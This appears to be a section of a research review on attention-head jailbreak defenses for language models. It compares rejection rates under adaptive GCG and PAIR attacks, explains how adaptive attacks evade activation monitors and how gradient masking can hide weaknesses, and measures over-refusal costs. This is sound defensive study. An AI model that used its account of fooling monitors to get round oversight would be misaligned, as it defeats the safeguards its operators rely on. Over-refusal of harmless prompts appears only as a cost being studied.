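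In the adaptive test, Obidov and colleagues trained each defense on 15 plain harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones, then attacked each model with 235 harmful requests per attack method. GCG used the defended model's internals, while PAIR used only its answers. The table gives attack rejection rates in percent. The last column comes from a separate test of AttentionSwitch, which used the same kind of training but stored prompts.

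| Model and attack | No defense | ASGuard | AttentionSwitch | AttentionSwitch, stored prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GCG | 90.6 | 91.1 | 98.3 | 97.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR | 71.5 | 68.9 | 78.3 | 98.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B, GCG | 58.3 | 60.0 | 71.5 | 92.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B, PAIR | 37.9 | 38.7 | 72.3 | 84.7 |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B, GCG | 35.3 | 62.6 | 87.7 | 94.5 |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B, PAIR | 30.2 | 51.5 | 75.3 | 89.4 |
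| Vicuna-13B, GCG | 71.9 | 73.6 | 90.2 | 95.3 |
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 47.2 | 46.4 | 92.3 | 99.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B, GCG | 91.5 | 94.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B, PAIR | 57.9 | 69.8 | 89.4 | 97.5 |
| Average | 59.2 | 65.7 | 85.2 | 94.7 |

AttentionSwitch helps against attackers who adapt. It cut the average share of successful attacks from about 41% to 15% and raised the rejection rate in all ten rows.

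Adaptation still nearly tripled the share of attacks that succeeded, from 5.3% to 14.8%. The 5.3% comes from the 94.7% rejection rate in the last column, which is closer to a fair comparison than the paper's main result on stored attacks, a rejection rate of 96.6%. The main result is harder to compare because it covers nine attacks and its training prompts included jailbreaks.

Adapting helped PAIR more than it helped GCG. AttentionSwitch's average rejection rate fell from 93.8% to 81.5% against PAIR and from 95.6% to 88.9% against GCG. PAIR needs only the model's answers, so hiding the model's internals is not enough to protect the model.

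The weakest result is for PAIR on Llama-3.1, where AttentionSwitch rejected 78.3% of attacks and the undefended model rejected 71.5%. Each figure has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. The same defense rejected 98.3% of stored PAIR prompts, a result that on its own would have suggested the problem was solved. On DeepSeek, more than a quarter of the adapted attacks got through with either method, but far more got through with no defense.

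Obidov and colleagues do not report how many steps or attempts the adaptive attacks used. Both attacks ran against the defended models, but they are general-purpose and do not exploit how AttentionSwitch sets its multipliers. An attacker with more time or a more specialized method would probably do better than these results suggest.

Three-quarters of ASGuard's average gain of 6.5 points comes from OpenChat. On the other four models, its results are often very close to those of the undefended model. However, ASGuard is designed to repair a known weakness using successful examples of the attack. Fifteen plain harmful prompts contain no such examples, so this test is a poor measure of how well ASGuard works when used as intended.

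An experiment on the stored attacks suggests why AttentionSwitch does better. When Obidov and colleagues replaced its changing multipliers with fixed ones, the average rejection rate fell from 96.6% to 82.9%. When they kept the changing multipliers but chose the heads first and the multipliers afterward, the rate fell only to 92.7%. Adjusting the multipliers to each prompt seems to matter more than exactly which heads the method selects. They did not repeat the experiment with adaptive attacks. Against those, this adjustment might also be a weakness, because the prompt shapes the queries that set the multipliers.

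Acting on heads may not be essential either. DDPO, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, adds a learned vector to the input of one layer. It rejected 79.5% of the adaptive attacks, less than six percentage points below AttentionSwitch. The adaptive comparison also leaves out ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, which rejected 96.1% of stored attacks after the same amount of training but made normal answers much worse. It is therefore unclear how much of AttentionSwitch's resistance to adaptive attacks comes from acting on heads.

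### Attention Sharpening

Hu and colleagues ran GCG against models using Attention Sharpening, a defense that lowers the softmax temperature to concentrate each head's attention on fewer tokens. They used 2,000 optimization steps on four models, the same as in their earlier attack on undefended models.

| | Temperature 1.0 (no defense) | Temperature 0.4 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
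| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | | 0.09 |

At temperature 0.4, the defense stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and at 0.2 it stopped nearly half. The average depends heavily on Qwen2.5. Without that model, attack success at 0.2 would fall only from about 0.35 to 0.27. Llama-3.1 was already hard to attack, so it had little room to improve.

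The test may also overstate the protection, because sharpening can make GCG's search harder without making the model safer. GCG uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output, to decide which parts of a suffix to change. For a given token, the sensitivity of its attention weight *a* to its own query-key score is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s} = \frac{a(1-a)}{T}$$

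If a head splits its attention 95/5 between two tokens, the sensitivity is about 0.05 at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, nearly all the attention goes to the first token, and the sensitivity drops to about 0.000002. A gradient-guided search could stall there even if a successful suffix exists, a problem known as gradient masking. GCG also tests candidate suffixes on the model, which limits the effect.

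PAIR would be a useful check because it does not need gradients. Hu and colleagues included stored PAIR prompts in their main test but used only GCG in the adaptive test. AttentionSwitch's performance fell more under PAIR than under GCG, so a defense tested only against GCG may look stronger than it is.

### Attacks on activation monitors

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that monitors of internal activations that caught most ordinary jailbreaks could fail almost completely against attacks designed to evade them. This is the most serious evidence against using head activations as an alarm. The monitors read the residual stream rather than individual heads, so the result does not automatically apply to head alarms. But several were linear classifiers much like AISA's probes, and there is no obvious reason a head's activations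 would be harder to manipulate. The main tests of head alarms used only known jailbreaks, which are a much weaker challenge than attacks designed to evade the alarm.

In the same study, the best probes usually caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts, even though their training data contained no jailbreaks. An alarm can therefore be very useful against people who reuse public prompts, and they probably far outnumber those who develop their own.

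Defenders can also reply that most users of a hosted model see neither its activations nor the monitor's score. In Bailey and colleagues' tests, attackers who could submit only text had only partial success, even though they could see the monitor's output. The researchers found no single piece of text that worked across different requests. An attacker who saw only the model's answers would presumably have a harder time.

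How much harder it is for an attacker to adapt depends on how the operator responds to the alarm. AISA forces a stock refusal when its risk score is high, so an attacker can tell from the answer that a prompt probably triggered the alarm. An operator who records the alarm and reviews the account later reveals much less, but the model may already have given a harmful answer.

Recording alarms has another advantage, since an attacker who adapts by trial and error has to make many attempts. If an alarm catches each attempt with probability *d*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one of *k* attempts is

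$$1 - (1-d)^k$$

An alarm that catches 20% of attempts has about a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each one and may find a style of prompt that the alarm consistently misses. The calculation also assumes that the attacker practices on the operator's own service. Someone with a private copy of both the model and the monitor could prepare without alerting the operator.

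### Retraining and combining monitors

A defender can retrain a monitor on the attacks that beat it. This should work against people who copy a published prompt, since they don't adjust it when the monitor changes. Retraining seems less promising against a determined attacker. Bailey and colleagues alternated between retraining the monitor and renewing the attack, and the attacker was still finding ways past the monitor after more than 70 rounds.

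A retrained defense may also be similar to the old one. Obidov and colleagues trained AttentionSwitch three times from different random starting points, and any two versions shared about 74% of their selected heads, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This consistency is evidence that the method finds something real, but it also means that an attacker who has studied one version already knows most of the heads in the next.

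Several monitors can be stronger than one if they fail on different prompts. If two monitors each miss 20% of attacks, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same prompts. Bailey and colleagues found that evading one monitor sometimes meant evading others, so two probes on the same activations are unlikely to be fully independent. Combining a monitor on attention heads with a classifier that checks the model's answer would probably help more than adding a second probe, because the attacker would also have to disguise the harmful content in the answer.

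The best long-term hope for activation monitors is that evading them makes a model worse at the task. Bailey and colleagues found that a model could write SQL database queries while evading monitors meant to detect SQL, but its code was wrong more often. If the same is true of complex harmful tasks, a monitor could make the answers less useful even when it fails to detect them. Their jailbreak results are less encouraging, because the model often continued to give harmful answers while its activations looked harmless.

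## What the defenses cost in ordinary use

A defense against jailbreaks also runs on ordinary prompts. It can make a model refuse harmless requests, give worse answers, lose general ability, or need more time and memory. These side effects can vary independently, so a defense that shows small ones on one benchmark may show large ones on another.

### What the benchmarks measure

The usual test for over-refusal is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "How do I shoot a goal in football?" OKTest has 300 prompts of this kind and ORBench-Hard has 1,000. All three use prompts that tend to provoke false refusals, so a rate of 10% does not mean that a model refuses 10% of ordinary requests. They also do not measure the quality of the answers when the model does not refuse.

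AlpacaEval tests answer quality with 805 general instructions. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Because the reference model is old and fairly weak, a defended model can get noticeably worse and still win. A simpler measure is the benign pass rate, the share of ordinary requests that get a helpful response. It falls when a model refuses or gives useless answers, but not when its answers decline from good to mediocre.

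Researchers mostly measure general ability with exams such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K. These rarely contain anything that sounds dangerous. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defenses on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. With two of the defenses, models refused less than 1% of standard reasoning, math and coding prompts, but refusals on XSTest rose by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points.

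Fine-tuning can also reduce refusals while damaging general ability. After Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, it refused 5.2% of XSTest prompts, down from 7.6%, but its MMLU score fell from 53.1% to 24.4%, about the level of random guessing.

The extra time a defense takes is the easiest drawback to measure but the hardest to generalize, because it depends on the hardware, the software and the length of the prompt and answer. Some studies instead count passes through the model, which doesn't show how long each pass takes.

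### The measurements side by side

The figures for AttentionSwitch and ASGuard come from versions trained on 30 examples, except for time, which is averaged over versions trained on 30 and 120 examples. Each row compares a defense with its own undefended model. The models and judges differ across rows, so the rows don't rank the defenses.

| Measure | Defense and model | No defense | With defense |
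|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal, XSTest | AttentionSwitch, five models | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | AttentionSwitch, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 13.2% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | ASGuard, five models | 8.6% | 11.7% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | DETAM, Llama-2-7B | 32.0% | 66.4% |
| Over-refusal, ORBench-Hard | DETAM, Llama-2-7B | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval | Attention Sharpening, four models | 83.2% | 80.7% |
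| Benign pass rate | AttentionSwitch, five models | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| Prompts with every instruction followed | DETAM, Llama-2-7B | 29.4% | 26.6% |
| MMLU | AttentionSwitch, five models | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| MMLU | AISA, Llama-3.1-8B | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Time per answer | AttentionSwitch, five models | 197 ms | 202 ms |

Of the attention-head defenses, DETAM increases over-refusal by far the most. With it, Llama-2 wrongly refused 166 of the 250 XSTest prompts (66%), up from 80 (32%) without a defense. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage because two competing defenses, SafeDecoding and PAT, raised the rate to about 78%. DETAM does compare well with SafeDecoding, since it also stopped slightly more attacks on the same model. But it still roughly doubled false refusals on these prompts.

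On ORBench-Hard, by contrast, the refusal rate fell. Extra attention to the core request may sometimes help the model classify it correctly as harmless. However, Llama-2 already refused almost everything on that benchmark, so the rate had little room to rise. Li and colleagues measured these side effects only on Llama-2, which is unusually cautious, and the effect on a more permissive model could be quite different.

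The average for AttentionSwitch combines uneven results. On Llama-3.1-8B, false refusals rose from 19 to 33 of 250 prompts (7.6% to 13.2%), while the rate on the other four models changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. With only 250 prompts, the size of the increase on Llama is uncertain, but the increase is probably not an accident of one training run, because three runs from different random starting points averaged 13.5%.

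AISA's design almost guarantees its unchanged MMLU score, because exam questions seldom get a risk score high enough for AISA to intervene. Its side effects fall on prompts that sound risky, and MMLU contains few of these.

### Time and memory

AttentionSwitch's extra 5 milliseconds come almost entirely from the version trained on 120 examples, running on one model, Gemma-3-27B. That version took 646 milliseconds per answer, compared with 590 for the undefended model and 587 for the version trained on 30 examples. Both versions adjust the same number of heads, so the gap probably reflects differences in the answers or the measurement rather than the method itself. The answers in this test had at most 128 tokens. AttentionSwitch acts only while the model reads the prompt, so its relative overhead should shrink with longer answers and grow with longer prompts.

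In the version Li and colleagues tested, DETAM's preliminary search for the user's intention doubles the inference time. They suggest that a small dedicated model could do this step with little overhead.

Hu and colleagues calculated the overhead of Attention Sharpening instead of timing it. They found that it needs no extra memory or passes. This is convincing as a count of operations, but speed in practice may also depend on whether a provider's optimized attention software supports the change.

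AISA adds little computation to most prompts. It adds more to ambiguous ones, those with risk scores in the middle range, because it also runs a small beam search that develops several candidate replies in parallel.

### Stronger settings cost more

Most of these defenses have a setting that trades protection for convenience. Song and colleagues varied AISA's thresholds on Llama-3.1-8B and measured the average harmfulness of answers to malicious prompts on a scale from 1 to 5.

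| AISA setting | Harmfulness | False refusals, XSTest (of 250) | False refusals, OKTest (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer above 0.4, force refusal at 0.85 | 1.30 | 14 | 62 |
| Steer above 0.15, force refusal at 0.85 | 1.12 | 47 | 95 |
| Single threshold at 0.5 | 1.24 | 23 | 88 |

Moving the lower threshold from 0.4 to 0.15 more than tripled false refusals on XSTest, while harmfulness, already close to its minimum, fell by only 0.18. The better choice depends on what the remaining harmful answers contain. An operator worried about help with weapons might accept 33 more refusals out of 250 tricky prompts, but the average harmfulness score does not show whether the change would prevent the most dangerous answers.

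Attention Sharpening has a similar trade-off in its temperature. Lower temperatures reduced both attack success and the AlpacaEval win rate, so Hu and colleagues chose a compromise for each model. At those settings, the win rate fell by 1.4 points on Mistral and 3.2 on Qwen2.5. A developer who chooses a temperature of 0.2 over 0.4 for its better resistance to adaptive attacks should also expect worse answers. Hu and colleagues did not test over-refusal, and the win rate is a poor measure of it because AlpacaEval has few prompts that a model might mistake for harmful ones.

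Training AttentionSwitch on more data has a similar effect. Going from 30 to 120 examples raised the rejection rate for stored attacks from 96.6% to 99.1%, but it also raised over-refusal from 10.1% to 13.0%. Over-refusal rose on all five models.

Some changes seem to make a defense stop more attacks while also reducing over-refusal. When Obidov and colleagues chose the heads first and their multipliers afterward, over-refusal was 14.4% instead of 10.1%, and the defense stopped fewer attacks. The benign pass rate hardly differed (97.4% against 97.7%), so testing only ordinary requests would have missed most of the difference.

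### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

The same detector would look excellent in a typical test. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, as in the ten datasets that Yin and colleagues used, 95% of its alarms would be real. The share is lower in the example because harmless prompts are far more common there.

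Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few attacks:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 prompts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |

A stricter threshold would normally miss more attacks too. But even if the detector caught only 60% of harmful prompts at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 38% of its alarms would be real. This assumes that one in 1,000 prompts is harmful, and the true share could be much higher on a service that attracts attackers.

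Small benchmarks cannot show that a detector's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1%. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless prompts, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. For a set the size of XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts, that limit is 1.2%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, and the prompts would need to resemble the service's real traffic.

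If 1% of harmless prompts resemble the tricky ones in XSTest, then by the same arithmetic AttentionSwitch's small loss on everyday requests matters far more than its similar loss on those prompts. The average rise of 1.4 points in over-refusal would mean about 14 more refusals per 100,000 prompts. The benign pass rate, which covers ordinary requests, also fell by 1.4 points, so about 1,400 more prompts per 100,000 would go without a helpful response.

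### Responding to an alarm

If the operator blocks every prompt the first detector flags, they block 4,995 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones. False alarms are less disruptive when the response is milder. For example, Zheng and colleagues' detector only adds a warning to the prompt.

AISA offers some evidence that a graded response reduces false refusals, though it also makes the model slightly less safe. Compared with a single threshold at 0.5, the graded response lowered false refusals on XSTest from 23 to 14 and raised harmfulness from 1.24 to 1.30. On an uncensored version of the model, false refusals fell from 12 to 6 and harmfulness rose from 1.43 to 1.59.

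The OKTest counts are harder to explain. In the detection tests, AISA passed 99% of the OKTest prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. If those tests used the same cutoff of 0.5, blocking should have added only about three refusals to the model's own. But the single threshold gave 88 false refusals, while the graded response gave 62. Some other difference between the runs must account for much of that gap, so the XSTest comparison is more reliable.

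A graded response can also make answers less helpful in ways that a count of refusals misses, since a judge may not count a vague or partial answer to a harmless question as a refusal. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defenses, gives an example from outside the head-based methods. With Aligner, which has a second model revise the answers, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 8.0%. The helpfulness score of its answers changed much more, falling from 65.2% to 29.8%.

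An operator can instead send flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate check. If a second detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would flag about 90 harmful and 250 harmless prompts out of 100,000. About 27% of the prompts flagged twice would be harmful, and the second detector would run on only 5% of traffic. Real detectors tend to misclassify the same prompts, so the gain would probably be smaller.

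### Harmless prompts about harmful things

Security researchers, doctors and content moderators often need to discuss dangerous subjects, and a defense that strengthens the influence of alarming words may hinder their work. DETAM's result on XSTest is direct evidence of this problem for short prompts, but the rest of the argument is inference from how the methods work.

In the toy example, multiplying the weight on "poison" by 5 raised a diverted head's contribution to refusal from 0.39 to 1.28. The increase would be the same if the surrounding text were a long first-aid question instead of a jailbreak, provided the head had the same attention weights and values. A real model has more information to distinguish the two, because earlier layers add context to each token's vector and other heads can detect a request for help. But the defense itself adds no information about whether the word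 appears in a threat or a medical question.

Quoted text raises a similar difficulty. When someone asks a model to translate a threatening message, a good search for the user's intention should select the instruction to translate, not the message. DETAM's search may select the threat instead, because its prompt contains the warning "A user may conceal their true intention" and requires the reply to begin with "The hidden intention is to". That wording is sensible for jailbreaks, but it implies that every request has a hidden purpose.

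Long prompts may be a particular problem for Attention Sharpening. If a head gives one word 10% of its attention and each of 90 other words 1%, the first word's share rises to 53% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 99.9% at 0.2. A head that combined information from a whole passage would then take almost all its information from one word. This could worsen summaries of long, harmless reports, and AlpacaEval is unlikely to reveal the problem because its instructions are mostly short.

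Alarms can make related mistakes, even though they do not change what the model reads. Yin and colleagues' detector did worse on real user conversations than on collections of attacks, which suggests that ordinary use contains harder cases than the standard tests. A provider could check for such mistakes by running a defense on prompts from its own medical or security customers, with and without quoted material, and having specialists judge the answers.

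### Comparing protection at equal over-refusal

A defense can block every attack by refusing every prompt. In *SoK*'s comparison of 16 defenses, Prompt Guard and Goal Prioritization both blocked all the harmful prompts, so they would tie in a ranking by attack success alone. But Prompt Guard also refused every harmless prompt, while Goal Prioritization refused 17.6% of them.

Defenses that act on heads can also reject attacks at similar rates but differ widely in how they handle ordinary requests. After training on 120 examples, ASGuard rejected 97.6% of attacks on OpenChat-3.5 and AttentionSwitch rejected 97.4%. But ASGuard's over-refusal rate was 35.6%, compared with 7.6% for AttentionSwitch, and its benign pass rate was 70.8%, compared with 97.0%. AttentionSwitch was clearly the better defense on this model because it interfered much less with ordinary use.

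*TERM* (2026) plots eight defenses by protection and over-refusal, so it is easy to see when one beats another on both. Choosing is harder when one defense is safer and the other refuses less, and the difference may come only from where their developers set the thresholds. A fair test would adjust each defense on separate prompts until it caused the same increase in over-refusal, then compare how many attacks got through. The increase matters more than the final rate because undefended models differ so much. Without a defense, Gemma-3-27B refused 2.8% of XSTest prompts and Llama-2 refused 32.0%.

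Hu and colleagues tried the opposite approach, adjusting the competing defenses to match Attention Sharpening's attack success and then comparing win rates. SmoothLLM was poorly matched because even the mildest setting they tried stopped 71% of attacks, against 49% for sharpening. Its win rate at that setting was only 66.1%. A milder setting might have given the same protection as sharpening with much less damage to the answers.

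Such a comparison also needs more prompts than XSTest has. At an over-refusal rate of 10%, the standard error with 250 prompts is about 1.9 points, so two defenses could easily appear equal when one refuses noticeably more often. With 3,600 prompts, the standard error would be 0.5 points.
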